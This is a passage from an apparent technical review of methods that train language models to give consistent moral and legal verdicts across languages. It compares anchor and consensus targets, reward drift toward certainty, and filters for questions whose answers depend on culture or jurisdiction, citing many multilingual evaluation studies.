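Making a model more consistent on questions that don't specify a country could make it less accurate on questions that do. Resck and colleagues tested this in two ways. They told each model to answer as a person from a given country and measured how often its answers matched that country's. They also asked the original BLEnD questions, which name the country. The table shows Llama's accuracy on both tests.

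| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained (%) | C-3PO (%) | C-3PO with soft consensus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the stated persona | 49.9 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| Knowledge of the eight training countries | 69.8 | 62.0 | 67.9 |
| Knowledge of other countries | 62.2 | 56.7 | 60.3 |

The other two models lost much less. Gemma's match with the persona fell from 58.4% to 55.9% and its knowledge scores fell by about two points, while Qwen's results hardly changed. Llama also gave more invalid answers after training, even though $\kappa_S$ counts them as disagreements. A measure of these answers rose from 0.028 to 0.118.

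Resck and colleagues suspect that Llama got worse because it adapts its answers to the language of the prompt more than the other two models do, so a single consensus had to override more of what it had learned. Llama also officially supports only two of the eight languages. The soft consensus in the last column, which uses all three refinements, recovered between two-thirds and three-quarters of each loss without significantly changing consistency, but the experiment doesn't show which refinement was responsible.

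A similar loss could occur with moral questions, and tests that measure only consistency would not detect it. A model that has learned to give one verdict on whether children must support their parents might become worse at explaining how people in China or Mexico see the matter, or at following a user's stated values.

### Who gets a vote

The outcome of a vote depends on which languages the developer includes. Without Spanish, the vote in the invented example is tied. Suppose the developer instead adds Urdu, and the model gives the same probabilities in Urdu as in Hindi. The vote is then tied at two each, the average falls to 0.48 and the geometric mean to 0.49, though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

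One remedy is to let similar languages share a vote. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that splitting one voter into identical copies changes neither type of mean if the copies' weights add up to the original weight. If Hindi and Urdu had half a vote each, the results would return to 0.57 and 0.60. Languages are never exact copies, so someone must decide how similar two of them have to be to share a vote. Weighting languages by number of speakers or amount of training text would give different results, and there is no technical reason to prefer any of these weightings on a moral question.

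The choice of languages matters even when there is a right answer. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang et al., 2025) tested three large models on difficult science questions in 17 languages. Qwen2.5-72B answered 70.0% of questions correctly in at least one of four randomly chosen languages, compared with 65.9% in at least one of four attempts in English. But the majority answer was right only 51.7% of the time across languages and 53.6% of the time in English. The other two models showed the same pattern. Adding languages to the vote didn't reliably help either, because accuracy depended on which languages were combined.

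C-3PO's balancing evens out how often training corrects each language, but it doesn't solve this problem because it changes neither the votes nor which languages vote. Resck and colleagues chose languages with different scripts, families and amounts of training data, but they settled on eight because that number was convenient for a training batch. They also pair each language with one country, so Arabic stands for Algeria and Spanish for Mexico.

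Giving each language an equal vote also can't correct a bias that the languages share. English had one vote in eight, but American answers made up 14.3% of Qwen's consensus targets, 13.7% of Llama's and 17.3% of Gemma's. An even split among BLEnD's 16 countries and its dummy option would give each 5.9%. Before training, the models already gave American answers to 10.2%, 11.4% and 13.6% of the test questions, respectively, so the vote seems to have strengthened this bias, although the targets came from a different set of questions.

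The trained models mostly didn't pick up this extra lean. The American share rose by about one point in Qwen and by less in Llama, and fell by about one point in Gemma. No country's share changed by more than 1.2 points in any model. Resck and colleagues don't explain why the models mostly didn't learn the lean in the targets, so a developer who trained on moral verdicts would need to check both the targets and the trained model for a similar bias.

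## Enforcing agreement only where one answer should hold in every language

A developer can train a model toward an anchor or a consensus on any set of translated questions, including ones that people in different countries have good reason to answer differently. Several of the researchers who built these methods want agreement on only some questions. They differ on which ones, and none of them chose with moral and legal verdicts specifically in mind.

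### Where researchers draw the line

Wang and colleagues limit CALM to questions whose answers don't depend on culture. They applied this test to whole benchmarks rather than individual questions, counting medical exams and commonsense questions as independent of culture. But a medical exam can include questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when a doctor must report a patient to the authorities.

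Resck and colleagues draw the line by user instead of by topic. They accept that a model should often adapt to the language on questions about a particular place, but not when it knows who the user is. If $M(u,x,\ell)$ is the answer to question $x$ from user $u$ in language $\ell$, the model is inconsistent when, for some pair of languages,

$$M(u,x,\ell_1)\neq M(u,x,\ell_2)$$

in meaning and not just in wording. The user is the same on both sides, so two people who live under different norms may get different answers. C-3PO goes further than this definition, because its training questions don't mention a user. It teaches the model to give the same answer in every language even when the language is the only clue to who is asking.

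Zhao and colleagues apply MPO only to safety rules, which they consider universal. Liu and colleagues warn against enforcing agreement too strictly, even with their own method, DCO.

Even in safety, it helps to sort questions before requiring one answer in every language. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as global or local. A harm was global if people everywhere would recognize it, and local if recognizing it required knowledge of a particular culture or its history. A Spanish request for a method of suicide was global. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao shouldn't go to school was local, because recognizing the harm requires knowing that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of the 7,419 prompts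 were local, and the share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

A local harm in this sense can still be a harm everywhere. The question about the Badjao is just as demeaning in French, and a model that misses this in French lacks knowledge. That is a reason to train for agreement, as long as the French answer changes to match the Filipino one. Tipping is different because the right answer varies by country, even though people anywhere can understand the question. A developer who excluded every local question from agreement training would wrongly leave out the Badjao question.

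### Error or adaptation

The main disagreement is over why a model's verdict changes with the language. The model may have made an error, perhaps because it understands Hindi less well than English. Or its verdict in Hindi may reflect how Hindi speakers tend to judge, which it learned from Hindi text. Agreement training with a sound target would remove the errors, but also what the model had learned about Hindi speakers.

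Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, argue that giving the same answer in every language is desirable where outside evidence can show which answer is right, but may be a distortion where the judgment rests on social and cultural norms.

The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| What to look at | If the model is making errors | If the model is following local norms |
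|---|---|---|
| Match with native speakers' judgments | Worse in languages the model knows less well | Similar in every language |
| Questions that people in both countries answer alike | Verdicts still differ | Verdicts match |
| Which languages get similar verdicts | No clear cultural pattern | Languages of culturally similar populations |
| Effect of stating the user's nationality | Verdicts still differ | Differences mostly disappear |

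Both explanations can be true of the same model on different questions. A good match with native speakers shows only that the model reflects their norms, not that its verdict is right, since most people in a country can be mistaken.

### Comparing verdicts with native speakers' judgments

In one test, Farid and colleagues gave 13 models dilemmas that people had judged independently in each of six languages. They scored the models with weighted F1, which reaches 1 when every verdict matches the human label. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If models answering in Hindi judged as Hindi speakers do, the Hindi score should have been much closer to the English one.

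This result doesn't show that the English verdicts would suit Hindi speakers better, because the labels for each language came from that language's own speakers. A set of dilemmas labeled by Chinese annotators comes closer to testing this, since the models judged the same items in all six languages. Scores were highest in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind and English slightly ahead of Chinese. Answering in Chinese gave the models no advantage in predicting Chinese people's judgments, but they predicted those judgments poorly in English too. On sets labeled by English speakers, the English scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, although the tasks differ and the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

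The models' reasons also varied less across languages than we would expect if the models were following local norms. Farid and colleagues had a language model classify the explanations that Qwen-3.5-27B gave for its verdicts. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common kind in five of the six languages, and reasoning from duty was the most common in Hindi. The researchers also found that in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the annotators' moral values, measured by a questionnaire, predicted the models' choices.

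Vicario and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with those in two large international surveys, which ask how far acts such as cheating on taxes, divorce and political violence can be justified, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers asked the model the same questions ten times in each language the surveys had used in a country. Its answers varied with the language but matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

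The model condemned nearly all cheating and bribery in every language, more strictly than most populations do. Its answers on abortion, divorce and homosexuality varied much less between countries than people's do, and they clustered around Western values. Its answers on political violence varied more than people's do. Agreement training would therefore reduce an exaggerated difference on political violence, but on abortion it would further narrow a range of views that the model already understates.

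The languages that get similar verdicts don't form obvious cultural groups either. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They compared the choices of 19 models with about 40 million human judgments from an earlier experiment. One of their examples does look like a response to local norms. The answers in German and Swahili saved a boy over an elderly man, while the answer in Chinese saved the elderly man, citing his experience and contribution to society.

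The overall results look less cultural. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by the choices that Llama-3.1-70B made in them, English fell into a group with Finnish and Chinese. In another group, which included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, the model chose to save animals over people more often than it did in the other languages. No shared moral tradition obviously explains either group.

English had no special advantage in this experiment. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with human preferences, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi and 0.38 in Chinese. For most models, the score had no significant relation to the language's number of speakers. That number is a rough measure of how much a model has learned in a language, though, because a language such as Hindi can have hundreds of millions of speakers but comparatively little training text.

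Some of the variation between languages may come from differences in wording, which translation always introduces, rather than from language as such. Jin and colleagues also reworded the dilemmas five ways within each of 14 languages and tested two Llama models on them. The models made the same choice on at least four of the five versions in 75.9% of cases. In the rest, rewording alone split the answers further.

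### When people in both countries agree

The clearest evidence of error would be a verdict that changes between two languages whose speakers agree. Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) provide something close to this in *HISTOIRESMORALES*, their French translation of 12,000 short English stories. Each story has a norm, a situation, one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it. Four French annotators reviewed a sample of 500 stories. They accepted 98% of the norms as fitting France, and clearly rejected only 1% of the "moral" labels and 4.2% of the "immoral" labels on the actions.

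The researchers then showed two models the norm, the situation and both actions, and asked which action to choose. Mistral-7B picked the moral one 93.8% of the time in English and 83.6% in French. Different norms in France probably don't explain the gap, since French people had endorsed nearly all the norms and the prompt stated the relevant one. Leteno and colleagues suspect that Mistral had too little French in its training data. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no gap, with 97.9% in English and 97.2% in French, so a model can avoid this kind of gap without agreement training. However, it refused to answer about four times as many stories in French as in English, an inconsistency that comparing verdicts alone would miss.

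Mistral's choices differed between languages on about 10% of the stories. To find out whether these stories were more ambiguous, Leteno and colleagues trained a separate classifier to label actions as moral or immoral, using only stories on which Mistral's choices had matched. The classifier was right 83% of the time on new stories of that kind and 72.6% of the time on stories where the choices had differed. In one story from the second group, a father wants to make his yard safer for his children. Installing cameras counts as the moral action and putting up an electric fence as the immoral one, which a reasonable person could dispute. The classifier's accuracy may have dropped partly because it had never trained on stories where Mistral's choices differed.

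Resck and colleagues asked models questions about everyday culture and found that stating the user's nationality made surprisingly little difference. They told each model to answer as a person from one of eight countries. Averaged over the countries, this raised $\kappa_S$, their measure of consistency, from 0.31 to 0.32 in Qwen, from 0.41 to 0.42 in Llama and from 0.58 to 0.62 in Gemma. If the models had been using the prompt's language as a clue to the user's background, stating that background directly should have raised consistency much more.

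Resck and colleagues did find, however, that provisional answers read from the middle layers of each network shifted toward the country stereotypically associated with the prompt's language. The models therefore seem to have learned real associations between languages and countries, and to apply them to cultural questions even when they have information that the user comes from somewhere else. This is an error in how the models use local knowledge, and training that erased the knowledge would be a crude way to fix it.

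### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, asked five models to judge 847 Reddit posts in English and in Chinese translation. The posts came from a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had found the poster at fault, the rate at which DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 agreed fell by more than 20% in Chinese. Claude 4.0 Sonnet's verdicts were stable.

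The same team's follow-up, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, added 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Nine models judged the dilemmas in all four pairings of dilemma language and reasoning language. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the share of dilemmas where a model found the dilemma's author at fault.

| What changed between English and Chinese | Reddit posts | Chinese dilemmas |
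|---|---|---|
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Language of the dilemma | 3.5 | 3.3 |

These are changes in overall rates, where verdicts that flip in opposite directions cancel out. If ten verdicts out of 100 change to "at fault" and ten others change to "not at fault", the rate stays the same even though a fifth of the authors get a different answer. On the Reddit posts, changing the dilemma's language flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning. On the Chinese dilemmas, it flipped considerably more in four of the nine models. Changing the language of the reasoning evidently makes a model more lenient or harsher overall, while changing the dilemma's language mostly affects which authors it blames.

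A developer could correct general leniency in Chinese by adjusting how readily the model blames people, without comparing individual answers. The reshuffling would remain, but an agreement loss could address it by working question by question.

Li and colleagues found little sign that the models adopted different values in Chinese. For each model, they ranked moral considerations, such as harm or loyalty, by how strongly they led it to judge more harshly. The rankings stayed similar across the language pairings, with an average correlation of 0.88. The greater leniency in Chinese doesn't look like a response to Chinese opinion either. In the dilemmas from the Chinese benchmark, the writer was at fault in half of the cases according to the original labels. The models blamed the writer in only 30% on average, and most became more lenient still when they worked entirely in Chinese. The researchers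 had selected and rewritten those dilemmas, so the 50% doesn't measure Chinese opinion in general.

Other explanations are possible. The models' reasoning in Chinese was only about a quarter as long as in English, so they may have deliberated less. Telling a model to answer in Chinese while applying English moral standards reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Li and colleagues also point out that bilingual people tend to judge more leniently in a foreign language, and suggest that the models may have learned a similar tendency from human text. Even if they did, it would be odd to protect the effect as a cultural norm, since people who show it hold the same values in both languages.

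### How much translation explains

A third possibility is that translation changes the dilemma itself. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, tested this on 51,744 English social media posts. Human annotators had marked which of five moral concerns each post raised: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Skórski translated the posts into Polish with Claude Sonnet, then trained separate classifiers on the English and Polish versions.

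The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random post that raises a concern above a random post that doesn't. For care on Reddit, it was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. Across both collections of posts, the gap was always below 0.02 and was largest for authority. Translation preserved most of the information about which concerns a post raised.

That is weaker than showing that translation preserves verdicts. A classifier can detect that a story is about loyalty and still miss the detail that decides who was disloyal. The labels also came from the English posts, and no Polish readers checked whether they still fitted the translated posts. In an audit of about 200 posts from each of ten subsets, 1.5% of translations had serious errors such as bad grammar or a reversed meaning. Others changed the tone. In one, the author asked whether it was wrong to sleep with a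 woman to break up a couple, and the Polish version used a much coarser verb, which makes the author sound worse even though the facts are the same.

Polish may also be an easier case than some other languages. *Beyond English*, a case study of Chinese, reports that machine translation often loses substantial cultural information and isn't good enough for complex moral assessments.

Even so, translation can't explain most of the differences between languages. When Li and colleagues changed only the language of the reasoning, the model read the same text, but its verdicts still shifted. The reasoning language also had about twice the effect of the dilemma language when they replaced their original translations with ones from Google Translate. Vicario and colleagues used the surveys' own wording in each language, and Farid and colleagues found the largest gaps on dilemmas that needed no translation.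 Each of the nine models in *Untangling* changed between 16% and 37% of its verdicts on the set of dilemmas where it was less stable, far more than a 1.5% rate of serious translation errors could produce. That error rate, however, comes from a different pair of languages.

Translation is a more plausible cause of the reshuffling that Li and colleagues saw when they changed the dilemma's language, because small changes in tone could push close cases either way.

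The evidence suggests that most of the measured differences between languages are errors rather than adaptations to local norms. Models match native speakers poorly in the languages where local norms should have helped them, and they give different verdicts in different languages where French and American people agree. But nearly all of this evidence is averaged over many questions, so a model may still have learned a real difference in norms on a minority of them. Training it to agree across languages on every question would damage its answers to that minority.

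### One law in several languages

Law often has formal rules about which texts count and whose law applies. Switzerland's Publications Act makes the German, French and Italian versions of a federal statute equally binding. The different language versions of EU legislation are also equally binding. If a model tells a German speaker in Zurich that a landlord's notice is valid, and a French speaker in Geneva that an identical notice is invalid, at least one of them got wrong advice.

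However, equally binding versions don't always match. In *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969), the European Court of Justice considered a scheme that let people on welfare buy cheap butter. Two of the four language versions, including the German one, required a coupon showing the buyer's name, while the others required only a coupon referring to the person concerned. The Court refused to read any version in isolation and chose the more liberal reading, because that was enough to achieve the scheme's purpose. In *CILFIT* (1982), it held that interpreting Community law involves comparing the language versions.

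The legal method reaches a single verdict by comparing the texts and considering their purpose. None of the usual training targets does this. With German as the anchor, the model would have learned the stricter rule in every language, and a vote among the four versions would have tied. A developer could imitate the legal method by showing the model every official version of a provision when it writes the target answer, then training it toward that answer in every language.

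A question about consumer rights under the same EU directive can have different correct answers in France and Poland, because each member state carries out the directive's goals through its own legislation. The difference comes from the country, so it would remain even if people in both countries asked in English.

The language of a question doesn't determine which country's law applies. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a tenancy normally falls under the law of the country where the property is, unless the parties have chosen another law. A Turkish speaker who rents a flat in Berlin therefore needs an answer in Turkish based on German law. If the model switches to Turkish law because of the language, agreement training could correct the error.

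Now suppose the Turkish question doesn't mention where the flat is. The tenant probably lives in Turkey, and a model that had learned to match its English answers might apply English or American law. Guessing the country from the language is also risky, and it hardly helps with Spanish, which is used in some twenty countries with different tenancy laws. In every language, the best reply is to ask where the flat is or to explain how the answer depends on it. To train for that reply, a developer would have to add a third verdict, such as "depends on the country", because a choice between "lawful" and "unlawful" forces the model to guess.

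### Choosing the questions to train on

A developer who accepts these distinctions needs a filter $m(x)$ that equals 1 if question $x$ should have one answer in every language and 0 if it shouldn't. The simplest approach is to apply the agreement loss only to questions where $m(x) = 1$. This may not be enough, because training on some questions also changes a model's answers to others.

Aakanksha and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in safety training. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on general data mixed with local harmful prompts, global ones, or both. Training on local harms alone cut harmful responses to global prompts by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did (66.2%). This spillover was welcome, unlike the loss of country-specific knowledge that C-3PO caused in Llama.

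One way to limit the spillover would be to add a second term for the questions that fail the filter:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_x m(x)\,D(x)+\lambda\sum_x\big(1-m(x)\big)\sum_\ell\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_\ell)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x_\ell)\big)$$

Here $D(x)$ is any agreement loss, $x_\ell$ is the question in language $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term, which keeps the model's answers to excluded questions close to those of the reference model. In the invented example, if the filter excluded the question, this term would keep the probability of "wrong" near 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Hindi, even if the reference model gave 0.2 because it misunderstood the Hindi. If the filter excludes a question by mistake, the model therefore keeps its errors on that question.

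The first kind of filter keeps only questions that state which jurisdiction's law applies or who is asking. A developer can produce such questions in bulk by adding a sentence such as "The flat is in Berlin" to every translation of a question. The filter works best for legal questions, where the added fact often determines the answer.

The filter can still let through questions that lack a single answer. "The flat is in the United States" doesn't specify the state, and tenancy law differs between states. Specifying a nationality helps even less with moral questions, because people from Mexico disagree with each other about euthanasia. Training on one verdict for "a Mexican user" could teach the model a stereotype. The filter also rejects questions that need no persona, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun.

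The target answer also needs checking. Resck and colleagues note that a model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language is consistent but ignores the user. The models they tested often let the language override a stated nationality, so a vote among their answers could easily produce a target that ignores the user in this way. A developer would have to measure how well the answers fit the persona separately from how well they agree with each other.

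People or a language model can instead label each question by whether its answer depends on culture. This covers questions without a persona, but it relies on the labeller noticing that other norms exist. Someone who has always lived where people tip may regard tipping as plain decency rather than a local custom.

Labels from several countries would help, but they can only correct questions already in the set. Leteno and colleagues acknowledge that their stories don't include strong differences between American and French norms, such as those about carrying weapons, so the 98% acceptance rate is weak evidence of how often the two countries agree in general.

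Using a language model as the labeller is cheaper but may introduce the bias that the filter is meant to catch. When Aakanksha and colleagues had GPT-4 and native speakers judge the same sample of responses from their untrained model, GPT-4 labelled 30.8% of them harmful and the native speakers 56.7%. They agreed on only about two-thirds of the responses. Judging harm differs from judging culture-dependence, but both require knowing how people in a particular place would take a text.

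The damage from wrong labels depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a labeller is right 90% of the time, both on questions that should have one answer in every language and on those that shouldn't. If 600 of 1,000 questions should have one answer, the filter passes 540 of those and 40 of the others, so 7% of the training set doesn't belong there. If only 200 should have one answer, it passes 180 of those and 80 of the others, so 31% doesn't belong. A filter that works well on safety questions could therefore do badly on contested moral dilemmas, even if its labels are just as accurate.

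**Agreement among people.** A developer could also ask native speakers of every language for their verdicts and enforce agreement only on questions where most people in each group agree. This replaces the labeller's guess about other cultures with evidence. But it is expensive, and a small panel may not show that the public is divided. It also treats any widespread disagreement as legitimate. If prejudice against the Badjao is common in one country, a question about their schooling could be excluded, and the model would keep giving a worse answer in that country's language.

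Dropping questions that the model answers differently in different languages would take almost no effort. The French stories suggest that this would remove some truly ambiguous cases, like the electric fence. But it would also remove every mistake that agreement training could have corrected, leaving only questions on which its answers already match. Disagreement is more useful for deciding which questions people should review first.

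## Anchor or consensus: what direct comparisons show

Published methods usually differ in several ways, so a higher score for one doesn't show that it had the better target. A few experiments change only the target, and all of them use questions with known answers.

### Early comparisons with classifiers

Zhou, Li and colleagues (*ConNER*, 2022) trained a model on labelled English text to find the names of people, places and organizations, then tested it in German, Spanish and Dutch. They also translated unlabelled sentences from those languages into English and penalized differences between the model's predictions for a name and for its translation. Treating the original-language prediction as correct gave an average F1 score of 78.9 out of 100. Treating the English prediction as correct gave 79.4, and penalizing divergence in both directions gave 79.8. Zhou and colleagues think the English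 predictions were a more accurate guide, while the original-language predictions kept the model from overfitting to English. The differences are small, and in Spanish, treating the original-language prediction as correct scored higher than treating the English one as correct.

In *XFEVER*, Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023) trained models on a task closer in form to giving a verdict, which was to classify whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. They used English examples and machine translations into five languages, and added one of three agreement terms to the ordinary loss on the correct answers. The table gives averages over the six languages for a smaller and a larger model. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

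| Agreement term | Smaller model, accuracy (%) | Smaller model, calibration error | Larger model, accuracy (%) | Larger model, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 7.5 | 88.3 | 5.0 |
| One-way KL toward English | 85.0 | 5.8 | 87.8 | 4.3 |
| KL in both directions | 84.9 | 3.1 | 88.2 | 4.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 85.2 | 3.3 | 88.1 | 2.8 |

The choice of term barely affected accuracy. Mixing the labelled translations into ordinary training, without an agreement term or paired examples, did slightly better than any of the terms (86.5% and 88.6%). The symmetric terms mostly gave better calibration. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the entropy that the KL divergence subtracts, which lets a model lower the loss by being less certain. The one-way term contains only the English entropy, while the two-way term contains the entropy of both languages. The smaller model's results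 fit this account. With the one-way term, its calibration error fell from 8.7 to 3.4 in English but rose from 7.6 to 8.4 in Japanese.

### One reward with three targets

The most direct comparison of an anchor with a consensus comes from Elhady and colleagues. Their reward for an answer is the logarithm of its share of a target set of answers, and they tried three targets for each language $\ell$:

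$$q_\ell(y)=\hat p_\ell(y),\qquad q_\ell(y)=\max\big(\hat p_{\text{en}}(y),\,0.01\big),\qquad q_\ell(y)=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}\hat p_k(y)$$

Here $\hat p_\ell(y)$ is the share of the model's sampled answers in language $\ell$ that equal $y$, and $L$ is the number of languages. The first target comes from the same language, so it rewards the model for repeating its own answers in that language but not for giving the same answer across languages. The second comes from English, with a floor of 0.01 so that the reward for an answer missing from the English samples isn't minus infinity. The third pools the answers from all languages.

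The training data was 1,000 school mathematics problems in English, without their answers. The model translated the problems itself, and Elhady and colleagues note that these translations are noisy. Training took 160 steps, each with 32 problems in every training language. The table gives the average accuracy on MGSM, in English and ten other languages, for each of two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Target | 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
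|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.1 | 44.2 |
| Same language | 38.7 | 48.8 |
| English | 40.4 | 61.0 |
| All languages pooled | 40.9 | 59.6 |

(Elsewhere they give 59.3 for the last figure, which is also the average of its scores by language.)

English was the better target for the larger model. Elhady and colleagues suggest this is because its English answers were less noisy and much more accurate from the start. Before training, it solved 78.6% of the problems in English and 60.4% in German, its next-best language. For the smaller model, which solved 52.4% in English and 48.8% in Spanish, pooling did as well as the English target. The two targets differed by half a point, or about 15 of 2,750 answers, which could easily be chance.

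Targets with similar average accuracy can also differ widely in individual languages. With the smaller model, the English target gave 38.8% accuracy in Bengali, compared with 21.2% for the pooled target. In Spanish, the pooled target did better, with 63.2% compared with 53.6%. Accuracy in English rose to 57.8% with the English target and fell to 50.3% with the pooled target.

The same-language target works as a control because it shows how much a model gains just by becoming surer of its own answers. This accounts for 5.6 of the 7.8 points gained with pooling in the smaller model, and 4.6 of about 15 in the larger one. But when Elhady and colleagues trained the larger model on Bengali alone, the pooled target should have consisted only of Bengali answers, making it a same-language target too. Accuracy still rose by 23.8 points in Bengali and by 15.6 on average in languages outside the training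 data. They don't explain why this worked so much better than same-language training in every language, so the control may understate what self-reinforcement can do.

Elhady and colleagues prefer pooling in general because it doesn't depend on English being the strongest language. With pooling, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 55.2% to 76.9%, but they didn't test the other targets at that size. They leave tasks without checkable answers to future work.

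### Why the reward favours certainty

Splitting the average reward into two parts shows why it favours certainty over matching the target:

$$\sum_y p_\ell(y)\log q(y)=-\mathrm{KL}(p_\ell\,\|\,q)-H(p_\ell)$$

The first part rewards matching the target. The second penalizes uncertainty, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found in their agreement terms. With a fixed target, the left-hand side is a weighted average of the values of $\log q(y)$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The model therefore gets the highest reward by always giving the target's most frequent answer.

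In the invented example, the model answers "wrong" with probability 0.9 in English, 0.6 in Spanish and 0.2 in Hindi. The pooled target is 57% "wrong" and 43% "not wrong". Matching this split in a language would earn an average reward of −0.68, while always answering "wrong" would earn −0.57. Training therefore pushes the model to answer "wrong" more often in all three languages, including English, where it already does so far more often than the pooled 57%.

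The pressure then grows because the training software recalculates the pool from new samples, so a 57 to 43 split can drift toward unanimity. At first, the reward for "wrong" is 0.27 higher than for "not wrong". If the three probabilities of "wrong" rose to 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3, the pool would be 65% "wrong" and the difference would be 0.62.

Slightly different starting probabilities can lead training to push every language toward the opposite verdict. The next table shows which verdict each target favours in the original example and when the Spanish probability is 0.35 instead of 0.6.

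| Target | Spanish at 0.6 | Spanish at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | "Wrong" in English and Spanish, "not wrong" in Hindi | "Wrong" in English, "not wrong" in Spanish and Hindi |
| English | "Wrong" in all three | "Wrong" in all three |
| Pooled | "Wrong" in all three | "Not wrong" in all three |

In the first version, the anchor and the consensus lead to the same result. In the second, the pool is only 48% "wrong", but that is enough to push the model's English answers away from the verdict it gives in English nine times in ten.

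The training algorithm can make a narrow majority count as much as a wide one. Elhady and colleagues use GRPO, which in its standard form rescales the rewards for the answers sampled for one prompt by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If a fifth of the Hindi samples are "wrong", each of them has a rescaled reward of +2 and each "not wrong" has −0.5, whether the pool is 57% or 99% "wrong".

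A penalty for moving away from the reference model could slow the drift. But at the weight of 0.001 used in these experiments, the best possible policy in the example still puts nearly all its probability on "wrong" in every language.

Elhady and colleagues report that the entropy of the model's outputs fell steadily during training while consistency between languages rose. We would expect this from the formula, although they measured entropy over the whole output, not just the final answer. On a contested moral question, the 43% might come partly from poor comprehension of Hindi and partly from real disagreement in the training text. This reward would remove both, and a measure of consistency would count both changes as improvements.

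*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied many rewards that come from a model's own confidence or from votes among its answers. It concludes that they all strengthen the model's initial preferences without adding knowledge. This works if the model tends to be right when it is confident, and fails badly otherwise. In the experiments, performance rose and then collapsed, at a point that depended more on the model than on the training settings. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, so the results Elhady and colleagues got with 1,000 problems may not show what longer training on more data would do. On moral questions with no answer key, a developer would find it hard to tell when performance had begun to decline.

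### A reward that keeps the split

The same problem arises in training on human preferences. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, and a language model that maximizes only this score will always give that answer. They also show that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't solve this, because it passes on the reference model's biases.

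Their remedy is to subtract the logarithm of the model's own probability of giving the answer. Applied to a pooled target, the reward becomes

$$r_\ell(y)=\log q(y)-\log p_\ell(y)$$

The corrected reward averages exactly $-\mathrm{KL}(p_\ell\,\|\,q)$, which is highest when the two distributions match. In the example, "wrong" would receive 1.04 in Hindi and −0.46 in English, while "not wrong" would receive −0.61 in Hindi and 1.47 in English. The probability of "wrong" would rise in Hindi and fall in English, and with the pool held fixed both would settle at 0.57. The software already counts how often each answer occurs in each language, so this correction would need no extra samples.

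Xiao and colleagues tested a version of the idea for free text on two models, which were trained on human preferences and not for agreement across languages. Their method removed less than half of the divergence between each model and the preferences it was supposed to reproduce, which fell from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B.

Keeping the split is useful only if it reflects judgment rather than error. If the Hindi probability of 0.2 comes from misreading the question, the pooled 57 to 43 split is partly a mistake, and this reward would train the model to reproduce it in every language. A developer would still have to decide which languages to include in the target.

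### Changing the direction of DCO

DCO, the method of Liu and colleagues, can work as mutual training or as something close to an anchor, depending on the two strengths that control how far each language moves. They compared three settings in English and Swahili on MMMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, keeping the product of the strengths at 1. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and the consistency after training, measured by RankC, which was 49.4 before training.

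| Setting | English strength | Swahili strength | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy | Consistency after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 |
| English as anchor | 0.1 | 10 | Slight gain | +4.2 | 56.6 |
| Swahili as anchor | 10 | 0.1 | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 |

Consistency rose in all three settings, and it rose most when the weaker language was the anchor. A developer without an answer key could measure only consistency, shown in the last column, and might therefore pick the setting that reduced accuracy the most.

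The results were more extreme with Yoruba, in which the model is even weaker. Equal strengths lowered accuracy by 15.9 points in English and 1.2 in Yoruba. Using Yoruba as the anchor lowered accuracy by 20.0 points in English and still lowered it in Yoruba. Using English as the anchor raised accuracy by 3.0 points in English and 1.4 in Yoruba. Here, though, equal strengths gave the highest consistency and the English anchor gave the lowest.

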